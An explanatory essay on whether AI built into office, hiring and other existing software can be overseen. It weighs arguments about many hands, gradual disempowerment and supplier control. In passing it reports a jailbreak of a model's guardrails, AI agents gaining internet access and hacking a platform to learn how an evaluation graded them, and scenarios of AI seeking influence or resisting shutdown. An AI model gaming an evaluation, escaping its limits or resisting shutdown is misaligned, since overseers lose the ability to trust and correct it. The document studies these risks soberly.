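# Why AI embedded in existing infrastructure may be hard to oversee

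## What embedded AI is and what overseeing it requires

Embedded AI is artificial intelligence that works as part of a product, data flow or procedure that people already use for another purpose. For example, an office program drafts the reply to an email, and a hospital's records software flags a patient who may be getting worse. A standalone tool is an AI product that people open, use and can close separately, such as a chatbot in a browser, although it can use the same model as an embedded one.

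Companies now build AI models into office software, hospital records, bank systems, military platforms and messaging apps, and people disagree about who, if anyone, then controls the AI. Some argue that nobody can see the AI as a whole or stop it, and that there is no counterparty, meaning someone who can agree to terms for its use and keep to them. Others answer that control remains with a few large suppliers, with the organisations that use the AI, or with the regulators who already supervise hospitals and banks. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different AI systems, companies and kinds of control in mind.

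### The component and the companies behind it

*Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026), a paper on software development, treats the model as one component of a larger product, alongside user interfaces, backend logic, data pipelines and connections to older systems. The surrounding software matters for oversight because its designers choose which records and instructions the model receives and how much of its answer the user sees, and testing the model alone doesn't cover those choices.

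Governments already distinguish embedded from standalone AI, though their terms do not always match ordinary usage. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires most federal agencies to list their uses of both kinds. *Recital 12* of the European Union's AI Act reserves "embedded" for AI that is physically part of a product. A model in a remote data centre that answers requests from an office program would therefore be "non-embedded" under the Act, although users encounter it as part of that program.

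The Act's term "stand-alone" can also mislead. An introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* (the Act's formal name) divides high-risk AI into systems inside products already covered by safety law, such as cars and medical devices, and "stand-alone" systems that mainly threaten fundamental rights. The second group includes hiring tools, so a hiring tool deep inside a personnel program can be legally stand-alone even though a recruiter would consider it embedded.

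An embedded model involves four roles. The developer trains the model. The host runs it on its computers, and is often a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services. The integrator builds the model into another product, and the deployer uses that product in its own work. These four, with the contracts and data flows between them, make up the supply chain. One organisation often fills several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a seller of models and the operator of a chatbot. A shared supplier is a developer or host that many organisations in one sector depend on.

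The AI Act has near equivalents for two of these terms. *Article 3* defines a "deployer" as a body that uses an AI system under its own authority, and a "downstream provider" as a company that integrates a model into a system. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), for example, uses "deployer" for whoever adapts a trained model for a particular use, which is closer to an integrator. The paper also points out that each company in the chain sees only its own part and none knows how everything works together, which is true under either definition.

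### Four abilities

Oversight is the ability to find an AI system, judge how it behaves, intervene, and hold someone answerable for the result.

Research on human oversight is most useful for understanding judging and intervening. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations and intervene if necessary, so as to reduce the risks substantially. Such an overseer stands outside the ordinary chain of decisions and can step in without handling each case, unlike a clerk who must approve every output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts a more demanding list of requirements from earlier work. An effective overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which a tired or drunk person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly.

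Overseers can be institutions as well as individuals. In a healthcare example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for describing oversight arrangements, regulators and accreditation bodies have the authority to order retraining, restrict a system's use or withdraw its certification. Besides legal authority, intervention requires technical competence, administrative capacity and the ability to build political support, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*. A point of control is a place in a system from which one party can change or stop what the AI does. The dispute over embedded AI is largely about how many points of control remain and who holds them.

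Definitions of human oversight tend to assume that the overseer already knows a system exists and where it begins and ends. That assumption is harmless for a chatbot but doubtful when AI is a component of a larger system. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which concerns AI that laboratories use internally, argues that conventional regulation suits standalone products with stable boundaries, and that deep integration makes the "system" hard even to delineate. Laboratories are an extreme case, since their models can modify code and start training runs, but ordinary software has a milder form of the same boundary problem.

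Holding someone answerable depends on the other abilities. *Don't blame me* (2026) explains that moral responsibility usually requires that a person's actions caused the outcome and that the person understood the situation well enough. In the paper's experiment about a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. An organisation can formally name someone as the responsible overseer without giving that person the necessary knowledge or control.

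### An invented example: screening job applicants

Suppose a haulage company has 400 applicants for twelve depot jobs. The company is invented, and so are its two ways of screening them.

At first, a recruiter at a haulage company uses a chatbot in her browser. She pastes in the job description and one CV at a time, asks for a mark out of ten with reasons, and copies the marks into a spreadsheet. The chatbot's developer runs the service on a cloud host's machines, the haulage company is the deployer, and there is no integrator. A year later, the company uses the same model inside the personnel software that already handles its payroll and holidays. The software's maker is now the integrator. The software sends every application to the model, with instructions the integrator wrote, and shows the recruiter a list of names ranked by "match".

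Anyone inside the company can find out about the chatbot by asking the recruiter, who knows she is using it. With the personnel software, only the integrator knows for certain which model produces the match figure and when it started doing so. The recruiter sees a new column in a familiar program and may take it for a keyword count. Her manager can learn from the contract or the release notes that a model produces the figure, if they mention it. The developer sees requests from the integrator's account but may not know which employers they come from. In both cases, applicants don't know that AI is involved unless someone tells them.

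Embedding has a less one-sided effect on judging the model's output, because the employer can judge less than before but the integrator can judge more than anyone could. A recruiter using the chatbot sees her own question and the whole answer, and she can run a crude test by pasting in the same CV under another name to see whether the mark changes. Once the model is inside the personnel software, the integrator keeps the prompts and raw answers. According to *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which deals with reconstructing losses that involve AI, organisations in the employer's position cannot realistically keep such records themselves. The evidence they can produce depends on how they configure the product and on the vendor's audit and export functions. The integrator could compare match figures across all its customers and notice a bias too faint to show up among 400 applicants,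 though it may not look.

The recruiter can stop using the chatbot by closing the tab and reading the CVs herself. With the personnel software, she can ignore the order of the list, though this takes some effort when it is the first thing on the screen. Her company can switch the feature off if the integrator has provided a switch, but it cannot rewrite the instructions that go to the model. The integrator can rewrite them, and can also replace the model or withdraw the feature for every customer in one release. The developer and the host could cut off the model in either the chatbot or the personnel software. In this case, embedding has added a point of control, the integrator, outside the company that is hiring.

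When a recruiter uses a chatbot, a rejected applicant can complain to one obvious person, the recruiter, who chose the tool, typed the question and read the reply. Once the AI is embedded in hiring software, the employer can point to the integrator's instructions, the integrator to the model, and the developer to its terms of service. This is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a result to which many people contributed. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) describes how terms of service for AI programming tools partly settle this in advance by setting out responsibilities and disclaimers. But the applicant isn't a party to the contract between employer and integrator and has to rely on the law. EU law classes hiring tools as high-risk, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026, Future of Life Institute online edition) has postponed the duties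 that follow from that classification.

### Platforms, data streams and institutions

The personnel software is a case of embedding in a platform, where a supplier adds AI to a product that many people already rely on. Microsoft's Office Copilot is the best-known example, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes it as an all-in-one service that embeds AI across users' workflows. The paper notes that people at the end of such a supply chain often have limited visibility into what happens upstream. But the product has a name and a seller, so they have somewhere to start asking questions.

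Overseers have less information when AI is embedded in a data stream, because one system's output becomes another's input and no person need read it on the way. If the haulage company's software passed its match scores for job applicants to a second program that booked interviews for everyone above a threshold, the makers of the booking program might not know that the scores came from a language model. A change to the model would alter who got an interview, even though nobody had changed the booking program. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) represents AI built by several organisations as a directed graph, a diagram of components joined by arrows, and warns that a flaw in one model's update can cascade to countless components downstream.

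An AI system can become embedded in an institution without any technical connection, when a procedure comes to depend on its output. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis from Montreal, argues that scores and images from AI systems increasingly influence municipal decisions. Mushkani also trained a model to predict residents' ratings of street pictures, then used it to produce citywide maps from about 45,000 images. Residents agreed more about some plainly visible qualities than about whether a street was inclusive, and Mushkani warns that relying on pictures alone limits what a city can govern this way. If a planning office wrote such a map into its rules for repair money, the limits of the pictures would affect the budget, and the rules would still require a score even if an official deleted the software.

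### Infrastructure and the timing of control

At that stage the AI has become something like infrastructure. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) writes that this happens when others organise their practices around the AI, taking part depends on access to it, and replacing it would cause serious disruption. Herrera draws on a much older study of a much smaller system.

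That study, Star and Ruhleder's *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), followed the Worm Community System, software for about 1,400 biologists who worked on a tiny nematode. Star and Ruhleder interviewed more than 100 of them in 25 laboratories. Most said they liked the system, but most had not signed on to it. Because a well-designed tool had failed to become part of the work, Star and Ruhleder asked "when" something is an infrastructure instead of what one is. For example, a cook treats the water system as a working part of making dinner, while a plumber treats it as something to repair.

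They listed eight properties of infrastructure, and two bear directly on oversight. Infrastructure is "sunk" into other structures, social arrangements and technologies, and it becomes visible when it breaks, as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out. They also called it "transparent", meaning that users do not notice it, which is almost the opposite of what the word means in AI policy. The match list is infrastructure to the recruiter and a piece of work to the integrator's engineers, so whether embedded AI is visible depends on whom one asks. The point about breakdown fits AI only partly, because a model that ranks good applicants too low still returns tidy lists. Unlike a server outage, this failure goes unnoticed unless someone checks for it.

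Deciding when to look is also difficult, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young and people can still control it, they cannot know enough about its harms to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018) quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and complain that writers cite it far more than they engage with the argument around it.

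Collingridge calls the later condition entrenchment. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) explains that technologies come to depend on one another as they spread, until the whole system continues on a fixed course. In its first month with the match list, the haulage company could easily drop it, but it has hired nobody yet and cannot tell whether the list is any good. After three years it has plenty of hires to judge by, but it has also cut its recruiting staff and timed its hiring rounds on the assumption that screening takes an afternoon.

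Liebert and Schmidt object that Collingridge is vague about what counts as early and late, and that he treats control as something outsiders such as politicians apply to a technology, when researchers and others inside the process shape it too. Collingridge did think people could act despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling recount his advice to keep options open, to favour many small units over a few large ones, and to prefer decisions with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. The chatbot has a low control cost, but the personnel software has a high one unless the company keeps a fallback, a tested way to keep the service running without the AI.

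Collingridge drew his cases from technologies such as nuclear power stations, high-rise buildings and the space shuttle, which stay much the same while people learn about them. An integrator, however, can replace the model inside its software after customers have come to depend on it. The haulage company would then find the software hard to give up but know little about the model now running in it, because its three years of records describe the old one.

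## The argument that embedding leaves no point of control

The haulage company can still telephone its integrator and complain. A more pessimistic argument holds that once AI runs through enough of an economy's software and procedures, such a call achieves little, because nobody at the other end controls more than a fragment. Political theorists, ethicists and AI researchers supplied the parts of this argument over several decades, mostly without office software in mind. In its strongest form it has four premises:

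1. Many separate parties, from the developer to the deployer, each perform part of what the AI does.
2. Each party sees only its own part, so nobody can judge how the whole behaves.
3. Other systems and institutions come to depend on the output, so withdrawing it does damage and meets resistance.
4. No party can alter or stop the whole, and none can agree terms on behalf of the rest.

If all four are true, nobody has a point of control over the whole and there is no counterparty, even though each party can still change its own part.

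A hiring practice spread over thousands of personnel programs has no single system to shut down and no one party that could be held to an agreement. A single AI agent, meaning one system that pursues a goal through its own actions, would be easier to deal with. People could try to shut it down, or offer it terms if it was capable enough to understand them, though a capable agent could resist shutdown or break its word.

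The conclusion depends mostly on the last premise, which does not follow from the other three. A car contains parts from many firms, few of which understand the whole vehicle, and its owner depends on it, yet the driver can stop it. Anyone who accepts the conclusion needs a further reason to think embedded AI is different.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands among government officials in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group. Thompson rejected both and argued for personal responsibility, which depends on whether an official helped to cause the result and acted voluntarily.

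Thompson returned to the problem in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), using oil spills and bank failures as examples, and rejected excuses that people in large organisations give, such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuse works for one person, it works for all the others, and then nobody is responsible. Ignorance is often not a valid excuse either. An executive can be at fault for a mistake on an oil rig without having foreseen that particular mistake, if strong incentives to finish quickly made that kind of mistake likely. By the same standard, an integrator could not excuse a biased match list by saying it did not know which applicants would lose out.

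Thompson concedes that even after an inquiry has blamed everyone who deserves it, the harm can exceed anything those people could reasonably answer for. He proposes naming overseers in advance who are answerable for the organisation's structure, so that people know whom to blame if the overseers leave a known defect in place. The overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because inside knowledge tends to come from friendships with the people under scrutiny. Thompson also admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem of many hands.

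Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of "many hands" to software in a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She identified four barriers to accountability: many hands, treating "bugs" as inevitable, the temptation to blame the computer, and software companies' practice of keeping ownership while disclaiming liability. Many hands arise at several levels at once. No one person in a software company makes every decision, separate teams write separate modules, finished programs rely on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault too. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) updates the essay for machine learning.

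Machine learning adds to the difficulty. A company may take a model trained by another company, itself the work of many people, and apply it to a purpose its makers never considered. Errors also become easier to excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can dismiss any single misdiagnosis as one of the expected 6%, and may blame a broader decline in accuracy on a bug when the cause is their own negligence.

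Even so, Cooper and colleagues call tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge". They attribute the barriers to how companies produce and sell software, which companies and lawmakers could change. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, is a standard teaching case for Nissenbaum's barriers. After the accidents, the US Food and Drug Administration restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25*. A regulator can make such changes without first deciding who was to blame.

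The literature on many hands therefore supports the claims that work is split and that each party sees little of it, but it gives much less support to the claim that nobody can intervene. For example, everyone on an oil rig can know who is able to close the valve, even if an inquiry never agrees on who caused the spill.

### Failure that nobody runs

Two essays by AI safety researchers come closer to explaining why people might not use a point of control, or why using it might not help. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano first distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that matter. A police force can reduce reported crime without preventing any crime, and a company can raise its profits by manipulating its customers. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue whatever people can measure, because a computer can try a huge number of strategies and keep those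 that raise the score.

In Christiano's account, people for a while notice the gap between the measure and what they want, and correct the measure. As the system grows more complicated, they also need machine learning to make the corrections, and the machine learning works towards measurable goals of its own. Meanwhile, people get richer, and well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. States that slow down fall behind. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, and that is when someone would be expected to use a point of control.

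Christiano also describes a more dramatic possibility, in which leaders of automated armies and bureaucracies give orders and nothing happens. That part of the essay depends on AI systems that seek influence for themselves, so it is not really an account of failure without agents. Christiano offers these as stories, not forecasts, and says any precise picture of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely.

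In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch gives a reason to think that no party can alter the whole system. He describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. One example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front.

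Critch's main illustration is a story called the Production Web. Companies adopt AI software that does most of their managers' work, and those that hold back lose business. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. They sell people cheap and plentiful goods, so nobody can show a court that they do harm. Eventually they use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks keep pace and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the others either do the same or decline. All the versions end the same way because competition to produce more drives each of them.

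In such a process, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough, since another would take over its role. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who contributed to the concept, writes in a comment that a market's structure, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, is then more predictive than any one firm's behaviour. Putting a person in charge of each decision may not help either. In an example from Critch, two countries have each promised to answer an attack with annihilation, and a false alarm starts the war whether a computer retaliates automatically or a human officer follows standing orders.

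But Critch does not conclude that control is impossible. He observes that it can be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to talk one person out of going. So his proposals concern the rules under which companies compete. He suggests reducing the pressure to produce to a tolerable level and introducing ways for companies to deal with one another that reward cooperation. He also endorses a proposal for private firms to compete at supplying regulation, as an example of a self-sustaining process that would protect people. He leaves the question of what level of pressure would be tolerable to further research.

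*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a scheme for classifying such risks, takes a similar view of gradual loss of control. Because this risk involves no single agent and no defining event to prevent, much of the work has to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs. Herrera makes a related argument about regulation, that checking each AI system for safety, accuracy and fairness is indispensable but leaves out how much others depend on the system, how concentrated its supply is and how hard it would be to replace. The argument is conceptual and has no data, so it identifies what to measure but doesn't establish how serious these problems are.

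### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most developed version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if no AI system sought power and every system did what its user asked. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because the institutions cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think that much of people's influence comes from this dependence, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

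In the economy, companies need workers and pay them wages, which the workers spend, so companies make what people want. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI does the work instead, most of the money stops going to workers, who then have less to spend and can no longer strike. Companies gain less by serving them and more by serving whoever has the money, which could include other automated businesses.

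Companies face several pressures to automate. AI systems are cheap to copy and do not tire, while employing people involves payroll taxes, minimum wages and years of training. A company that insists on close human supervision may lose to a competitor that does not. The expectation of automation can itself speed it up, because young people have little reason to train for jobs that seem likely to disappear, and the resulting shortage of trained workers gives companies another reason to automate.

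States also depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and mostly obey the law without being forced. This gave governments reasons to build schools and extend the vote, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue, but voters would have less to bargain with, and ministers might rely on AI for legal advice and to draft laws. The closest existing cases are rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue rather than taxes on their citizens, and tend to be less accountable to them.

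The argument is least precise about culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as things that spread from person to person, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and pass on material themselves, so an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", the erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered later training data, and other companies' models could take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

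A loss of influence in one area makes the others harder to defend. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, which weakens the laws and attitudes that might have restrained them. Fixing the problem in one institution can also move it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy food again, but they now rely for their income on a government that no longer needs them. If the same government regulates AI-made media to protect its citizens, it also gains power over what they hear.

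The evidence for this argument is uneven. The figures for wages and spending come from an economy that still needs workers, so they cannot show how institutions would behave in one that didn't. Rentier states show that the mechanism can operate, but many of them had oil money before they had strong parliaments. Citizens of an established democracy would already have votes, courts and savings they could use to resist.

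Gradual disempowerment also depends less on embedding than it first appears. It results from replacing people, whatever form the replacement takes. The haulage company contributed to it by cutting its recruiting staff, but it could have cut them just as easily after buying a standalone tool that read CVs. Embedding may speed up the process, because a company can switch on a feature in software it already owns more easily than it can reorganise a department. But not every reason to worry about lost jobs is evidence that nobody can control an office program.

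Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy. The first is to measure people's loss of influence, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complex legislation has become. The second is to limit AI's role by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting what AI systems may own. The third is to give people stronger means of influence, such as faster and more representative democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue faithfully on their behalf. The fourth is fundamental research on how to keep a whole society of people and machines responsive to human interests. They expect the limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to avoid a rule the more profit it costs them. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

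### Objections and replies

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on one another can do harm as readily as good, so people who notice a problem cannot count on using one institution to correct another, as they do when a state regulates a market. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence governments and public attitudes. Correction can therefore fail for a long time, but governments did eventually restrict smoking, so the failure need not be permanent.

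Another hope is that people could live on shares in AI companies once their wages had gone. Against this, Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example suggests that ownership alone does not guarantee influence during rapid growth, although the aristocrats were far from losing everything.

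*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, argues that gradual scenarios all assume technical progress in AI continues without interruption while people steadily lose influence. If progress stopped while companies still needed many workers, those workers would keep much of their bargaining power. A deliberate interruption, such as a law or a strike, would count against the scenarios more directly because it would show that someone could still intervene.

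Critch's stories depend on a different assumption, that companies adopt whatever is most efficient. In a review published with Critch's post, the reviewer objects that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. He still recommends the post to everyone he mentors and expects that more detailed scenarios could answer most of these objections. Another reviewer calls the post a distraction, arguing that the biggest dangers do come from AI systems acting as agents. Critch had written that the two perspectives complement each other, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body.

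Christiano was among those who disagreed with Critch in the comments. He asked why the owners would end up ruined if every company's AI really served them. He argued that an AI that keeps its board content while leading it towards disaster is not doing what the board wants, and that the obvious remedy is to fix that AI. Critch answered that boards could lose control gradually, with each accepting a little less of it to keep up with the others while wishing the others would stop.

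They also disagreed about how quickly competition would eliminate companies that care about people. Suppose two companies earn the same return, and one reinvests 99% of its income while the other reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people's needs. By the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,900-fold. At that rate, eliminating the second would take a very long time. The gap widens much faster if human supervision also slows the second company's decisions, which is closer to what Critch fears. Other commenters thought a few powerful governments could force a slowdown anyway, since they already regulate companies for far smaller reasons.

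### When six parties have to agree

These disagreements partly depend on how many parties an intervention needs. Suppose six independent parties could help to correct an embedded AI, and each is willing with probability 0.9. If the correction needs all six, it succeeds with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If any one of them can do it alone, it fails only when all six refuse, about once in a million cases. The gap between the two success rates is even larger when each party is as likely to refuse as to help.

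| Parties needed | Each willing with probability 0.9 | Each willing with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 53% | 1.6% |
| At least four | 98% | 34% |
| Any one | 99.9999% | 98% |

Switching off the AI in a single product, such as the match list, usually takes only one party, and each party added to the supply chain is another that could cut it off. Repairs are harder because they can require several parties to cooperate. To find out why good applicants rank low, an investigator may need the haulage company's hiring records, the integrator's prompts and the developer's knowledge of the model, and one refusal can stop the investigation. A promise not to reuse applicants' data also depends on cooperation, since it holds only if every party with access to the data keeps it.

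Competition further increases the number of parties that must act. If one integrator withdraws its match list on principle, its customers can move to a rival, so ending the practice across the market requires every supplier to stop. Critch describes this situation, and it is where the claim that no party can alter the whole is most convincing. A law binding all suppliers would replace their separate decisions with one, at least in the country that passes it.

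The calculation also assumes that the parties decide independently, but competitors often don't, because they face the same pressures. In the extreme case where all six always make the same choice, the chance of success is 90% whether the intervention needs one of them or all of them. Shared pressure therefore removes most of the safety of having several parties who could each act alone.

A willing party also can't act on a fault it hasn't seen. If each of the six independently has a 10% chance of noticing that the match list is wrong, the chance that at least one of them notices is about 47%. In more than half of such cases, all six would have a working off switch but none would know to use it.

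## The argument that control remains with suppliers, users and regulators

The six parties in that calculation were equals, but in real supply chains thousands of products may call models from a few developers, and those models run on the machines of a few hosts. In all three replies to the pessimists, somebody controls embedded AI, but the replies differ on who. The supplier view is that developers and hosts control it, because they can log a model's use, restrict it or withdraw it. The normal-technology view is that organisations adopt AI slowly enough for their own managers and existing regulators to keep control of it. The private-power view, held by scholars of platforms and infrastructure, is that a few companies have control and the public has too little say in how they use it.

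### Suppliers that can switch off a model

Either the developer or the host could cut off the model behind the haulage company's match list, which would also cut off the AI in every other product that relies on the same service. The developer can also log requests, refuse some kinds of request and change how the model answers.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for using hosts in this way. It proposes that hosts, which it calls compute providers, protect models from theft, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify who customers are and what kind of work they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules.

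Hosts already collect much of this information to bill customers. A host can probably tell from a customer's hardware use whether the customer is training a large model or running a finished one. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot currently see what went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues compare the arrangement to aviation and banking, where governments require airlines to check passengers' identities and banks to stop illicit payments. Far fewer companies can host the most advanced AI than can run a bank, so a regulator would have fewer to deal with.

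The proposal fits embedded AI only loosely. Heim and colleagues are concerned with the most capable models and with customers whose computing costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer a ready-made model, such as the one the personnel software uses, though they add that the same powers could help there. A host can see that a developer's machines are answering many requests, but not that some of the answers rank applicants for depot jobs. The argument that suppliers keep control is therefore much stronger for stopping a model than for judging what it does in a particular product.

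Hosts also need a reason to act. Heim and colleagues based their case study on an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. Under it, the US government was starting to require hosts to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed a federal instruction for hosts to use their technical abilities without changing the abilities themselves.

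An episode from June 2026 shows that a supplier's control can be strong but imprecise. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* recounts that Anthropic released its Fable model with guardrails meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Users got past them within days. Three days after the release, the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off access for everyone.

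The shutdown cut off people to whom the order did not apply. Embedding would make this problem worse, because a developer that sees only an integrator's account cannot know who is using the product. Identity checks like those Heim and colleagues propose would help only if integrators carried them out too.

Other points of control lie further up the supply chain, in chip production. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists companies that are hard to replace, including ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips; TSMC, which manufactures the chips; and Nvidia, which designs them. Governments can restrict exports at these stages. But export restrictions do not stop a model from running on chips already sold, so they are no use against a faulty match list.

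### What downloadable models change

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone can then download the model, adapt it and run a private copy that the developer has no control over. Who can still intervene depends on where the copy runs.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can do | What the host can do | What the integrator can do |
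|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Log, restrict, change or withdraw it | Cut off the developer | Change its instructions or stop using it |
| A downloaded copy on rented machines | Nothing to the copy | Measure its computing use or cut off the integrator | Log, change or remove it |
| A downloaded copy on the integrator's machines | Nothing to the copy | There is no separate host | Log, change or remove it |
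| A downloaded copy on users' own devices | Nothing to the copy | There is no separate host | Send an update, which users may not install |

Suppose 1,000 integrators have built the same model into their products, and someone discovers that it marks down applicants with gaps in their employment. If all the products use the model through the developer's service, the developer can fix them all by correcting the model once. If they all run downloaded copies, each integrator has to replace its own, and the developer may not know whom to warn. Even if 95% of the integrators replace their copies, 50 products will still have the fault.

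Hosts keep some power over copies of a model that run on rented machines. Heim and colleagues suggest that a host could refuse to run a model that lacks a licence. The customer could then move to a host in a more permissive country, which is one reason Heim and colleagues think the scheme needs international adoption. The customer could also buy its own machines.

Downloadable models help oversight in other respects. A developer cannot alter a copy that somebody else holds, so an integrator could keep one version for years, and the haulage company's hiring records would still describe the model in use. Using a variety of models also offers protection, because an attacker who finds a weakness in one model can exploit every product that relies on it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. That comparison comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer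 scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They grant that closed models may be easier to monitor, but they would put control mainly with the organisations and people who use AI.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over several decades. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A model can improve quickly, but someone has to build a product around it, and organisations have to rearrange their work before they benefit. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because the gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Similarly, 40% of US adults used generative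 AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They attribute this to the difficulty of testing complex models. But that difficulty does not always keep a tool out of use. In one of their examples, hospitals used a tool from the records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

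They list the parties that could control AI from the most centralised to the least: governments, model developers, application developers, deployers and end users. They would usually give control to the least centralised party possible. They prefer regular audits, monitoring that alerts someone when behaviour changes, narrow permissions and reversible actions to having a person approve every output. That person either starts approving everything or slows the organisation until a less careful rival overtakes it. The haulage company, for instance, could forbid automatic rejections by the software and have a recruiter read a random sample of low-ranked CVs each month.

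Regulators have to step in where customers cannot judge safety for themselves. Companies raced to cut corners in meatpacking, mining and early aviation, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of harm. The self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. They admit that social media went differently, because it is far harder to trace a harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car. Harm from the match list is also hard to trace, since an applicant whom it ranks too low sees only a rejection letter. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument provides no assurance about military platforms.

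*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people who have access to AI do not necessarily use it for anything important. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing over decisions to AI.

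The same guide concedes that people had time to decide how to use the internet when computers were expensive and connections slow, whereas new AI features now reach everyone at once. This matters more for embedded AI, because an integrator can add a ranked list to the recruiter's screen in an ordinary update, and she may be following its order before anyone at the company has decided to adopt it.

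### How the forecasts fared in 2026

Some of these expectations have already failed, according to the people who held them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) responds to events at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the best-known incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

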